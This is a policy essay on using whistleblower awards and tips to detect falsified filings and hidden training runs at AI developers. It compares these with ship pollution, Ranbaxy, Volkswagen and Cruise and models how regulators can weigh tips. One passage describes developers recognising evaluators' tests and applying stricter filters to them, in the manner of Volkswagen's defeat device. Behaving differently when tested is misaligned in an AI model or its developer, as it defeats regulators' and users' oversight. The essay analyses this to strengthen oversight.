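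EU law requires member states to check waste handling on 15% of the ships that call at their ports, but the auditors found that only six states met the target in 2023.

### Waiting for an American port

Shipping companies and their lawyers object that the award encourages crews to let pollution continue. International safety rules require companies to name a "designated person ashore" to whom any crew member can report a problem. According to Maritime Professional, some whistleblowers instead collected photographs, videos and notes for months, then gave them to the Coast Guard at the next American port. Michael Chalos, a lawyer for shipping companies, told the Center for Public Integrity that owners who spend heavily on compliance "can't outbid the government".

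The objection has some merit. A crew member who reports the first discharge to the company may stop the pollution but earn nothing. Waiting improves the evidence and may increase the eventual fine, much as whistleblowers in Medicare cases can gain by letting losses grow. In one Texas case, a man gave the Coast Guard hundreds of photographs a few days after signing a company declaration that he knew of no violations. The government requested a $500,000 award, but the court reduced it to $200,000 after the ship's operator objected.

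In a Maryland case, the operator argued against paying a whistleblower who had stayed silent for eight months. It said the crew member had plenty of chances to speak, since in that time the ship called at 16 ports, company superintendents visited four times, and a classification society, which certifies ships, inspected it twice. But the company apparently learned nothing from any of these visits, which is evidence of how little they achieved. Cruden made a similar point, asking "how else would you know?" when questioned about companies' dislike of the awards.

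Crew members also have good reasons to fear reporting while still at sea. They live and work with the officers they would be accusing, and may be far from any outside help. One seafarer told Bernhard and colleagues that he lost his job after telling the chief engineer that the dumping was wrong. He found work on another ship, but others who speak out end up on blacklists. All five whistleblowers in that investigation insisted on anonymity. In the Gannet Bulker case, the crew member who contacted the Coast Guard suffered retaliation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty and Agrees to $1.75M Fine in MARPOL Case* (2025).

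Reporting to head office isn't always safer or more useful. On the P/S Dream, senior managers already knew about the pollution. At Princess, the chief engineer told his subordinates that the superintendent ashore wouldn't want to pay for proper disposal. The Swift Winchester's superintendent did act, but the crew still had to go to the Coast Guard later. If awards had required reporting internally first, some of these crew members would have had to warn the people responsible in order to qualify.

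Maritime Professional proposed a more flexible approach, in which courts would consider how long the whistleblower had waited, whether the delay was justified, whether the company had a credible reporting system, and whether pollution continued in the meantime. Courts already have the discretion to do this, and the Texas award suggests that they sometimes use it. With clear standards, crew members would know in advance that waiting could reduce their award. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a smaller award for an engineer who had a safe way to report a missing required test but watched the model go into wide use without it.

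### How far the comparison with AI holds

Secret ship pollution most resembles hidden AI training violations in how few people witness it. Bernhard and colleagues report that often only the engine-room crew know about illegal dumping, and that sometimes even the captain does not. Captains must sign the Oil Record Book but may not understand it, much as an executive may sign a compute figure that an engineer supplied. The earlier estimates suggest that at most about ten people at an AI developer could recognise understated compute or a falsified filing.

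In both ship pollution and AI training, a false record can give authorities grounds to act even when the underlying violation happened outside their jurisdiction. A developer could train a model in a country whose regulator has no interest in it, just as a ship can dump oil in international waters. If the developer then gave the European Commission a false figure, the Commission could act on that figure without having authority over the data centre.

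But this works for ships only because every large ship must keep an Oil Record Book. An engineer who dumps oil has to either record the discharge or falsify the book. California doesn't require a report on each training run, so a developer that stays silent about one hasn't necessarily lied. A law requiring developers to keep a continuous log of large runs, including their compute and safety tests, would close part of this gap. A skipped test would then leave either a blank or a false entry, and an engineer who knew the truth could identify it.

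Physical evidence is harder to find at an AI company than on a ship. A seafarer can film oil pouring from a hose, and an inspector can look for the hose or for oil in a sewage tank. An engineer who reports an undeclared training run could supply job logs or messages, which a regulator could compare with power bills. A skipped safety test leaves nothing to film, so the case might depend on a message telling staff to go ahead without it, or on several people's memories.

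The awards would also have to be larger. The average payment of $161,000 is probably several years' income for many junior seafarers, but it is only 8% of the $2 million in equity that the AI engineer in the earlier example could lose. Half of California's maximum penalty would be $500,000, a quarter of that amount. Half of a $300 million European fine would be $150 million, compared with $2.1 million for the largest award to one person in the 1993–2017 ship cases.

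Perhaps the most important difference is that ships have to come into port. An official with legal powers then walks on board, so a crew member doesn't need to find the right agency or arrange a secret meeting. An oiler on the cargo ship Chem Faros quietly handed a Coast Guard inspector a note explaining where to find the magic pipe. A crew member on the Capitola confided in a visiting minister, who called the Coast Guard.

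Routine visits also give informants some cover, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. The chief engineer of a ship entering Baltimore has to expect a Coast Guard visit whether or not someone has sent the Coast Guard a video beforehand. To give AI insiders the same protection, a regulator would have to visit every large developer regularly and, each time, compare its training log with its machines and interview engineers in private, including those with nothing to report.

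## Falsified filings in medicine and diesel emissions

Inspectors can visit a company and miss a fraud. In December 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected a factory in Paonta Sahib, India, owned by the generic drug maker Ranbaxy, and found nothing wrong. When inspectors returned 14 months later with information from a former employee, they found that staff routinely threw away raw test data.

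### Ranbaxy's invented test data

The FDA relies on drug companies to supply their own test results, much as the European Commission relies on AI developers to estimate their own compute. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) is the fullest account of how Ranbaxy abused this trust. It draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, though parts rest on the memories of former employees.

The first clue came when World Health Organization (WHO) inspectors visited a contractor that tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs and found identical results for different patients. On 18 August 2004, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked Dinesh Thakur to find out how far the problem went. Thakur managed the company's research information, so he could see both the test records and the filings. He gave each of his project managers a region of the world and told them to compare the two.

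Within ten days they had enough for a preliminary report to the chief executive. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Kumar later told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The directors said almost nothing, and Kumar resigned within two days.

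Thakur stayed, but without Kumar's protection. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company accused him of viewing pornography at work. He denied it, claimed the IT department had planted the evidence, and resigned in April 2005.

On 15 August he emailed the WHO and regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil under a false name, posing as a scientist whom Ranbaxy was forcing to falsify data. He got no reply. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an official there persuaded him to join a conference call. The FDA found his information credible, and within two months its compliance staff had asked for urgent inspections.

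Thakur also told the FDA that Ranbaxy had fabricated documents overnight while inspectors were visiting, so FDA staff recommended collecting records on the day inspectors asked for them. The FDA still gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was normal for foreign inspections. In January 2006, Thakur warned that senior managers had moved into the factories to produce the missing paperwork.

Even so, in February the inspectors found the stability-testing chambers at Paonta Sahib full of samples with no logbook to identify them. Stability tests show how quickly a drug breaks down, and companies must run them at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2012), Ranbaxy often ran all three tests on the same day or within a few days, and gave the FDA false dates. Some batch records carried the signatures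 of employees who were not in the factory on the day they supposedly signed.

Outside consultants working for Ranbaxy identified the stability-testing problems in 2003 and 2005, according to *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013). Their warnings did not stop the company from filing false annual reports in 2006 and 2007. An independent audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if the auditor reported only to the developer.

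### From the first email to the settlement

The dates in the table come from Eban and the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

| Date | Event | Months since Thakur's first email |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur emails regulators | 0 |
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib and a second factory, Dewas | 6 |
| June 2006 | FDA sends a warning letter and stops considering new drugs from Paonta Sahib | 10 |
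| February 2007 | Investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 18 |
| April 2007 | Thakur files a qui tam suit | 20 |
| September 2008 | FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs | 37 |
| February 2009 | FDA announces that Paonta Sahib falsified data | 42 |
| January 2012 | Justice Department files a court-enforceable agreement to reform the company | 77 |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty and the company settles | 93 |

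Ranbaxy paid $500 million, with $150 million for the criminal charges and $350 million for the civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. Prosecutors charged no executives. The guilty plea covered false statements to the FDA and certain drugs sold in the United States, not Thakur's wider findings about Brazil and other markets. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* notes that nobody determined liability for the civil claims beyond what the company admitted in its plea.

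The award cannot explain why Thakur came forward. In March 2007, 19 months after his first email, he learned of an organisation that helps whistleblowers, and only then did he find a lawyer. Until then, he told Eban, "I had no idea what a whistleblower was." The prospect of money may have helped him keep going, and it gave a law firm a reason to take his case.

The FDA approved 11 of the 30 Ranbaxy drugs in the 2008 import ban after Thakur's first contact. In the opinion for a later lawsuit, *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd et al v. Burwell et al*, Judge Howell (2015) adds that the FDA tentatively approved five drugs from the same factories it was investigating. The agency revoked two of those approvals in 2014, calling them errors.

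Ranbaxy caused some of the delay. The company took more than a year to hand over audit reports that the FDA had requested. Howell found that the company's summaries of those audits had deceived the FDA into thinking Ranbaxy had fixed the problems, in a passage quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015). The FDA also had reasons to be cautious. Thakur's contact there told him that the allegations could bring down the whole company, and that it would be terrible to lose on a technicality.

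An AI regulator that took as long to act would miss the training run. If the hypothetical developer had started its 90-day run the day Thakur sent his first email, the run would have finished in mid-November, three months before the inspectors arrived. The developer could have completed 31 such runs in a row before the guilty plea.

Delay also does more harm in AI than in medicine. A drug company keeps making the same pills, so even a late import ban protects future patients. Once a training run ends, the regulator can restrict how the developer uses the model but can no longer prevent its creation. Late penalties also deter less. For an executive who discounts the future at 10% a year, a $500 million penalty after seven years and nine months is equivalent to paying about $239 million today.

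The six months before the first inspection matter more for stopping a violation than the 93 months before the settlement. An AI regulator could probably act faster, because it could demand job logs without sending a team to a foreign factory. But Thakur's first emails to four regulators went unanswered, so an AI regulator would need staff who could recognise a credible tip within days.

### Interviews with pharmaceutical whistleblowers

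Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) describe experiences similar to Thakur's in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*. They identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 federal cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them, 22 of whom had worked for the company they accused. Most of the cases concerned illegal marketing or overcharging the government, so they resemble Thakur's personal experience more than the type of fraud he reported.

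Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to solve the problem inside the company. Twelve said their employers dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed. Courts keep qui tam suits secret at first, but some companies could guess who had sued because the same person had already complained internally.

The insiders were often new to their jobs. Sixteen of the 22 came across the fraud after joining the company or being promoted. At Ranbaxy, Kumar and Thakur had both come from other drug companies, Kumar two months before he ordered the inquiry and Thakur 14 months before it. People who have worked elsewhere may see a practice as wrong when long-serving colleagues regard it as normal. An AI developer that hires from its rivals therefore brings in potential witnesses, and would bring in fewer if it used AI agents instead of hiring people.

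Reporting was hard on the whistleblowers. Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from their employer, ranging from isolation to threats and dismissal. This broadly matches the court records that Dey and colleagues studied. Only two of the 22 still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. At least eight described devastating financial losses, and six had divorces or other serious family problems. Thirteen of the 26 interviewees reported stress-related illnesses, including panic attacks, migraines and shingles.

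The whistleblowers' cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and many whistleblowers worked on them throughout. Fourteen insiders actively helped investigate, for example by secretly recording colleagues or copying files. An AI engineer who did this would take a further risk, because much of the useful evidence would also be a trade secret.

All 26 received money, with amounts ranging from $100,000 to $42 million after tax and legal fees and a median of $3 million. Yet most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. The median award exceeds the AI engineer's $2 million in equity, so covering lost equity may not be enough to make reporting feel worthwhile. Still, 22 of the 26 believed what they had done was important.

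Every interviewee denied that the award had motivated them. Only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others mostly learned of the option from family, friends or a lawyer they had consulted about something else. They were more likely to mention integrity, public safety or justice. Five feared they would be blamed if the fraud came out.

Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies, found it difficult to accept the interviewees' denials that money had motivated them. It pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from settlements in December 2010. But Ven-a-Care was a business, so its motives are weak evidence of what motivates an employee whose career is at stake. Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) dismissed the study as a summary of conversations with 26 people. Kesselheim and colleagues accept that interviewees may have given the answers that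 made them look best.

The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. Everyone in the study had won, whereas Leder-Luis found that most healthcare whistleblower suits recover nothing. Whistleblowers who lost probably fared worse. The study also leaves out employees who solved a problem internally, so it cannot show how often internal complaints succeed. It leaves out people who saw a fraud and said nothing, the people an award would need to persuade.

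### Volkswagen's emissions on the road

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's false filings. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer must certify that the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test because their software detected test conditions, such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the software reduced these controls.

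In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected American diesels to be clean enough to serve as an example to Europe. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that neither the equipment nor diesel engines in general were to blame.

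This worked because Volkswagen had made a claim about how its cars behaved, and anyone could obtain one, so the researchers did not need the company's records or permission. The law also set a numerical limit, and the Volkswagens exceeded it by far more than any plausible measurement error.

But even when outsiders can test a product, they may not do so for years. The cars had been on sale in the United States since 2008, so the deception had lasted about five years before researchers measured the emissions. The measurements also did not reveal why emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much.

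According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty, an employee told Californian officials in August 2015 that the cars treated emissions differently during tests. Supervisors had instructed staff not to reveal this. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception two weeks later, about 16 months after the researchers published their results. In 2017 it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The researchers had detected the violation without an informant, but people inside the company explained it and supplied much of the evidence of intent.

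### Cruise's report on a driverless-car crash

More recently, an AI developer filed a false report. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's written report to the federal road safety regulator the next day left out the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

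California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its order suspending Cruise's permits that Cruise had shown its officials video that ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the later movement from another government agency and then asked for the full recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators, but the order does not credit any of them with reporting it.

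The department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the false report, while 37 months passed before the FDA blocked Ranbaxy's imports. The crash happened on a public street, the car recorded it, and Cruise needed a permit that the state could suspend at once. A hidden training run involves no public event that would prompt questions, and none of the American laws described earlier requires a permit to train a model.

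### Which AI filings outsiders could test

The closest AI equivalent of Volkswagen's certificate is a published statement about how a released model behaves, such as a claim that it refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. Researchers can test that claim by sending the model their own requests, although AI safety frameworks rarely contain a limit as clear as the nitrogen oxide limit.

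Researchers would also have to guard against developers detecting tests, as Volkswagen's software did. A developer could recognise an evaluator's account, or questions from a well-known test, and apply stricter filters to them. Using ordinary accounts and new questions would make this harder, just as testing diesel cars on real roads did. The developer could also say that it had changed the model since the original test, so regulators would have to require it to keep a copy of the version described in the filing.

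The Ranbaxy case shows a limit of product testing. In February 2009, the FDA announced that Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data in drug applications, but said it had no evidence that the drugs failed to meet their quality specifications (FDA, 2009). By Eban's account, the FDA's own tests had shown that one of them, an acne drug, degraded too quickly. A tablet can be good even if the company invented the test results in its file, and chemical analysis cannot show what day someone tested it.

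| What an AI filing states | Could outsiders test it after release? |
|---|---|
| How often the released model refuses dangerous requests | Yes, with enough access and the right version |
| What the released model is unable to do | Partly, since a success disproves the claim but a failure does not prove it |
| Total training compute | Only very roughly, without the developer's records |
| When the developer ran a safety test | No |
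| Whether the test came before wide internal use | No |
| The risks of a model kept for internal use | No, because there is no release |

The first two rows concern the product, while most of the others concern the company's conduct. For the rows about conduct, an AI regulator would be in the FDA's position at Paonta Sahib. Inspectors there found the false dates only by examining the factory's own records, after Thakur told them the records were worth examining.

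## False, mistaken and strategic tips

Dinesh Thakur's account of Ranbaxy was true, but an official reading his first email had no way to know that. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty. How much it can rely on insiders depends partly on how many bad tips it receives along with the good ones, and on how easily its staff can tell them apart.

### Lies, errors and private motives

A **knowing falsehood** is a report that the sender knows to be untrue. For example, an employee who expects to lose their job might falsely report that a safety review was skipped, so that a later dismissal looks like retaliation.

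An **honest error** is an incorrect report that the sender believes. Suppose an engineer sees 60,000 chips busy for two months, can't find the model on the European Commission's list, and reports an undeclared run, but the chips were doing inference for customers. The rules make such mistakes easy because exploratory research doesn't count towards the European total. An engineer who includes it could sincerely report a run that never crossed the threshold. An engineer who mistakes inference for training could still be right that the work counts towards the total, because inference that produces synthetic training data may count.

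A **strategic tip** is true, or partly true, but the sender chose its timing or contents for private gain. A dismissed employee might hold it back until severance talks fail. A rival might send it the week before a product launch, and someone seeking an award might wait for the penalty to grow, as shipping companies accuse some crew members of doing. A tip can also mislead by omission. A rival could accurately report that a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but leave out that the developer had notified the Commission.

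Motive is a poor guide to a tip's accuracy, because a resentful former employee may have a genuine job log and a sincere colleague may have misread one. If a strategic tip is completely true, the regulator has still detected a violation, though perhaps later than it could have.

### Tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC runs the best-documented award programme. In the year to September 2025 it received about 27,000 tips, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people had also sent many tips in the two previous years. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, from the American law firm Carlton Fields, gives their totals for those years, and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) gives the overall numbers.

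| Fiscal year | All tips | From two people | From everyone else | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 | $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | $60 million | 456 |

(The figures are rounded, so the 2024 row does not add up exactly.) Over the three years, two people sent nearly half of all tips. Without their tips, the number was flat in 2024 and rose by about a third in 2025, whereas the total rose sharply in 2024 and slightly in 2025. The totals were therefore a poor measure of fraud or of employees' courage.

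The SEC does not call the two people's tips false or say how many of the other tips came from insiders. Many of the others probably came from investors. Senders classified 55% of tips as concerning market manipulation or fraudulent investment offers, and only 11% as concerning company disclosures and accounts, the category closest to a falsified filing.

The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the 2026 fiscal year. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 awards the year before. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, still describes the agency as growing more "stingy". In the first quarter of that year, the SEC denied every award claim it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

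SEC awards are a poor measure of how many tips were true. Between 2023 and 2025, tips rose by half while the money paid out fell by 90%, and the quality of tips is unlikely to have fallen that far. The SEC was also bringing fewer cases over that period, and awards come only from successful cases, often years after the tip.

The number of tips may soon become even less informative. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge in tips to artificial intelligence, and that some of these tips may become "compelling" cases. If a chatbot can write a fluent, plausible accusation in seconds, good writing is no longer a sign that the sender made an effort.

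### Retaliation complaints

OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, also handles complaints from employees who say that an employer punished them for reporting something, and it publishes the result of each complaint. As of May 2026, its latest figures were for the 2023 fiscal year. The table uses OSHA's counts to compare all of that year's complaints with six years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies.

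| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 23 (0.6%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| The two sides settled | 868 (23.8%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 2,154 (59.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| The employee took the case to court instead | 42 (1.2%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| The employee withdrew | 562 (15.4%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 803 |

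The rates of merit findings and settlements don't show what share of complaints were true. A critic of whistleblowers could cite the first row to claim that 99% of complaints are baseless, while a lawyer for whistleblowers could add the settlements and claim that about a quarter succeed. Employers sometimes settle weak claims to save legal fees. They have the most reason to settle the strongest claims before OSHA rules on them, which helps explain why so few complaints reach a finding of merit.

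The complaints also concern the punishment, not the original report. If an engineer correctly reports a skipped test and loses their job in layoffs the company had already planned, OSHA could rightly dismiss the retaliation complaint even though the report was true. A complaint can also fail because it is late, however good the evidence is. Under the main workplace safety law, an employee has only 30 days to file.

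### Why a rejected tip may be true

In 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, more than five times the number it paid. It turns down claimants who came forward only after investigators had asked about the subject, had no information of their own, told somebody other than the SEC, or gave information its staff never used. These stated reasons have little to do with lying. In one case the SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had collected no money from the offender.

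An AI regulator with the same rules would reject some accurate tips. If two engineers reported the same undeclared run a week apart, the second report might add nothing to the case. If a third engineer reported it after the regulator had demanded the company's job logs, that report would not count as voluntary.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, applies similar tests. In November 2026 it paid $11 million to 14 whistleblowers in one fraud case and turned down six others. *CFTC Grants $11M To 14 Whistleblowers In Fraud Case* (Jarvis, 2026) lists missing documents and insignificant information among the reasons for the rejections.

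The Justice Department has historically joined fewer than one in four qui tam suits. The whistleblower can continue alone if it declines, but lawyers commonly estimate that around one in ten declined suits recover any money, compared with roughly nine in ten of those the department joins. Declined suits do worse partly because their evidence is weaker, but also because of the refusal itself, since a whistleblower who loses the help of government investigators often can't afford to go on.

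Some suits that the Justice Department declines to join lead to very large settlements or verdicts. In 2022 the drug company Biogen paid $900 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a suit that its former employee Michael Bawduniak had filed ten years earlier and pursued without the department. The $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, still under appeal, also came from such a suit.

### Do awards attract invented claims?

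American court cases show little sign that awards tempt people to invent violations. Dyck and colleagues did not find more frivolous suits in healthcare, where employees can more often win awards, than in other industries, and their working paper suggested extending awards to corporate fraud in general. In Dey and colleagues' study, larger awards were followed by more suits, and the extra suits also seem to have had some merit.

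Both findings concern lawsuits, which require a lawyer. A lawyer who works for a share of the award loses money on a hopeless case, and so has a reason to turn it away. Tips sent through an online form don't go through this screening, as the SEC's two most prolific correspondents show. An AI regulator that accepted tips online should therefore expect more unfounded ones than the qui tam evidence suggests.

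Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2021), in *Whistleblower rewards, false reports, and corporate fraud*, model when awards bring out true reports without also paying for false ones. A court judges the whistleblower's allegation, and if the allegation fails, the whistleblower may face a second case for making it up. The court can make mistakes in both cases. The authors find that awards, penalties for lying and standards of proof have to be set in relation to one another. Where retaliation is severe, both awards and penalties for false reports have to be larger. Where courts are inaccurate or penalties for lying are mild, award programmes may not be workable.

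A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let A be the award, S the penalty for a false report and R the honest reporter's expected loss from retaliation. An honest report wins with probability h, and a court wrongly punishes the honest reporter with probability e. A lie wins with probability f, and a court punishes the liar with probability g. Assume the liar has already left the company and so has nothing to lose from retaliation. The award attracts honest reporters and not liars if

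(R + eS)/h < A < gS/f

An award that satisfies both conditions exists only if

S > fR/(gh − ef)

For the engineer with $2 million of equity to lose, the penalty for lying has to exceed about $334,000 if the courts judge tips well (h = 60%, f = 5%, g = 50%, e = 2%). With a penalty of $400,000, any award between about $3.3 million and $4 million works. If the courts judge tips less well (h = 50%, f = 20%, g = 30%, e = 10%), the penalty has to exceed about $3.1 million. Few employees could pay that, and an honest one would face a 10% chance of owing it.

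Awards would therefore be riskiest for claims such as a skipped review, where a court may have only one person's word against another's.

### How far one tip should move a regulator

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a given developer has an undeclared run this year. If it has one, there is a 40% chance that somebody sends a tip. If it has none, there is still a 5% chance of a tip, through malice or error. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a run once a tip has arrived:

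(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 14%

Among 1,000 such developers, 20 have an undeclared run, and eight of those are the subject of a tip. Of the 980 with no undeclared run, 49 are also the subject of a tip, so eight of the 57 tips are true.

The tip is probably wrong, but it still raises the probability of a hidden training run sevenfold. A year without a tip is much weaker evidence, because it lowers the probability only from 2% to about 1.3%.

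A second tip helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that once we know whether there was a run, one person's report makes the other's no more or less likely. The two probabilities are then squared:

(0.02 × 0.40²) / (0.02 × 0.40² + 0.98 × 0.05²) ≈ 57%

Colleagues are rarely independent. They may have misread the same dashboard, or one may have heard the story from the other over lunch. Suppose that with probability c the second person simply does whatever the first did, and otherwise decides independently. The effect on two matching tips is severe:

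| Chance that the second person copies the first (c) | Probability of an undeclared run after two tips |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 14% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of copying removes more than half of what the second tip added. This is because two independent false tips coincide in only one case in 400 (5% × 5%), while a false tip and its copy require only one mistake. A regulator that receives two tips should therefore ask each person how they know. An engineer who saw the job logs and a finance manager who saw the cloud bill together provide stronger evidence than two engineers from the same team.

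### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build laboratories on trucks for producing biological weapons. The Germans gave him the code name Curveball and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, all of them from him.

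The Germans would not let the Americans question him. According to the Robb-Silberman Commission, the presidential inquiry that reported on the affair in 2005, only one American official met him before the war. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell relied on this eyewitness when he described the laboratories to the UN Security Council, and cited three other sources as confirmation. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already judged one of the three, an Iraqi defector, to be a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report.

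The commission concluded that Curveball had made up his story. He had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started on the programme. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

Analysts could check parts of his account all along. He had described trucks driving in and out of a particular building, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Analysts supposed that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Because they treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment, no photograph could have convinced them that he was wrong.

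An AI regulator could fall into the same habit, because developers that hide training runs would also hide the traces. If inspectors found no unusual power use, someone who believed the tip could say that the company had moved the work elsewhere. That would sometimes be true, but the regulator should decide before the inspection what result would count against the tip.

The comparison has limits because a national regulator can order a developer to hand over its logs and can usually question the informant, at least through a lawyer. A false tip would normally lead to a wasted inspection. The danger is greater if the regulator takes drastic action, such as halting a training run, on the word of a source it can't question.

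### Sorting tips without losing the honest ones

In the Bayesian example, a tip is eight times as likely when there is a run as when there isn't (40% against 5%), and that ratio determines how much a tip raises the probability of a run. A remedy for bad tips therefore has to reduce false tips by a larger proportion than true ones. Halving only the false tips would raise the probability after one tip from 14% to about 25%, while halving both kinds would leave it at 14% and lose half of the detections.

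**Matching tips to compute records** requires nothing more from the person reporting. Suppose power or cloud records show a matching load for 90% of true tips and 20% of false ones, some of which would describe large inference jobs. A match raises the probability that a tip is true from 14% to about 42%. Without a match, it falls back to 2%, where it started. These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that the records come from somebody other than the developer. If the developer wrote them, a tip that contradicts them may be the one the regulator needs. The method also helps little with tips about skipped safeguards, which leave hardly any trace in compute records.

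To protect honest insiders, the regulator would have to collect the same records from every developer each quarter, and not only after a tip.

**Asking for details that can be checked**, such as dates, the cluster's name and the number of chips, makes lying harder. Someone inventing a violation has to guess details that an inspector can test, and an engineer who has made an honest mistake may discover it while looking them up. But only a few people may know the details, so a precise tip can reveal who sent it. Other people will know too little to be precise. A regulator that refused vague tips would turn away a data-centre technician who knows only that something large ran in building four. It would do better to use the details to decide which tips to examine first, and to ask the technician what else the company's records might show.

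**Penalties for knowingly false reports** discourage people from inventing tips, and the United States already has them. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, and an SEC whistleblower who wants an award must make a declaration under penalty of perjury. Honest whistleblowers may worry that a regulator will mistake an error for a lie, especially if the company has better lawyers. This fear will be strongest among people with partial knowledge, who make up most of the potential witnesses to a training violation. Requiring proof that the person knew the report was false, and stating that requirement prominently on the tip form, would reassure some of them.

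**A reasonable-belief standard** protects a person from retaliation if someone with the same training and information could sensibly have believed the report, even if it was wrong. The engineer who mistook a large inference job for an undeclared run would probably qualify, but the employee who invented a skipped review would not. Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, in which any report brought protection, shows why some such condition is needed. However, employees have to guess what a court will later think reasonable. New AI rules make that harder, since even lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover a model kept for internal use.

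Limits on repeat filers reduce the number of filings. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. The rule covers only award claims, so it would not by itself stop someone from sending 12,000 tips. A cap on tips would prevent that, but it could also silence a safety tester who had seen four skipped tests, or an engineer who kept adding evidence to an earlier report. Grouping tips by sender, so that someone's thousandth message waits behind another person's first, would save nearly as much time as a cap without excluding anyone.

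These rules do little about a true tip that is deliberately delayed. The SEC addresses that problem by adjusting the size of awards. In 2025 it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It also presumes that a claimant who did none of these things should receive the maximum 30%, as long as the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million. This approach rewards prompt reporting, but an engineer who has spent a year finding the courage to report may decide it is too late to be worth it.

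The regulator's next step should depend on the cost of being wrong. If a step costs C and its benefit when the tip is true is B, the step is worthwhile once the probability that the tip is true exceeds C/B. Suppose catching an undeclared run is worth $10 million. A $20,000 check of existing records then makes sense for any tip with more than a 0.2% chance of being true, and a $500,000 inspection makes sense for any above 5%, which includes the single tip at 14%. An order to halt the run, which would cost the developer $5 million, needs a probability above 50%. Two tips would just reach that level if they were independent, but not if the tipsters had talked over lunch.

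## What AI company insiders have reported so far

Regulators rarely publish the tips they receive, so most of the publicly known disclosures by AI insiders were made openly or to journalists. None of the disclosures described here alleged an undeclared training run or a false report of training compute. Most were about risk, company culture or security, though a few came close to alleging that a company had skipped a safeguard.

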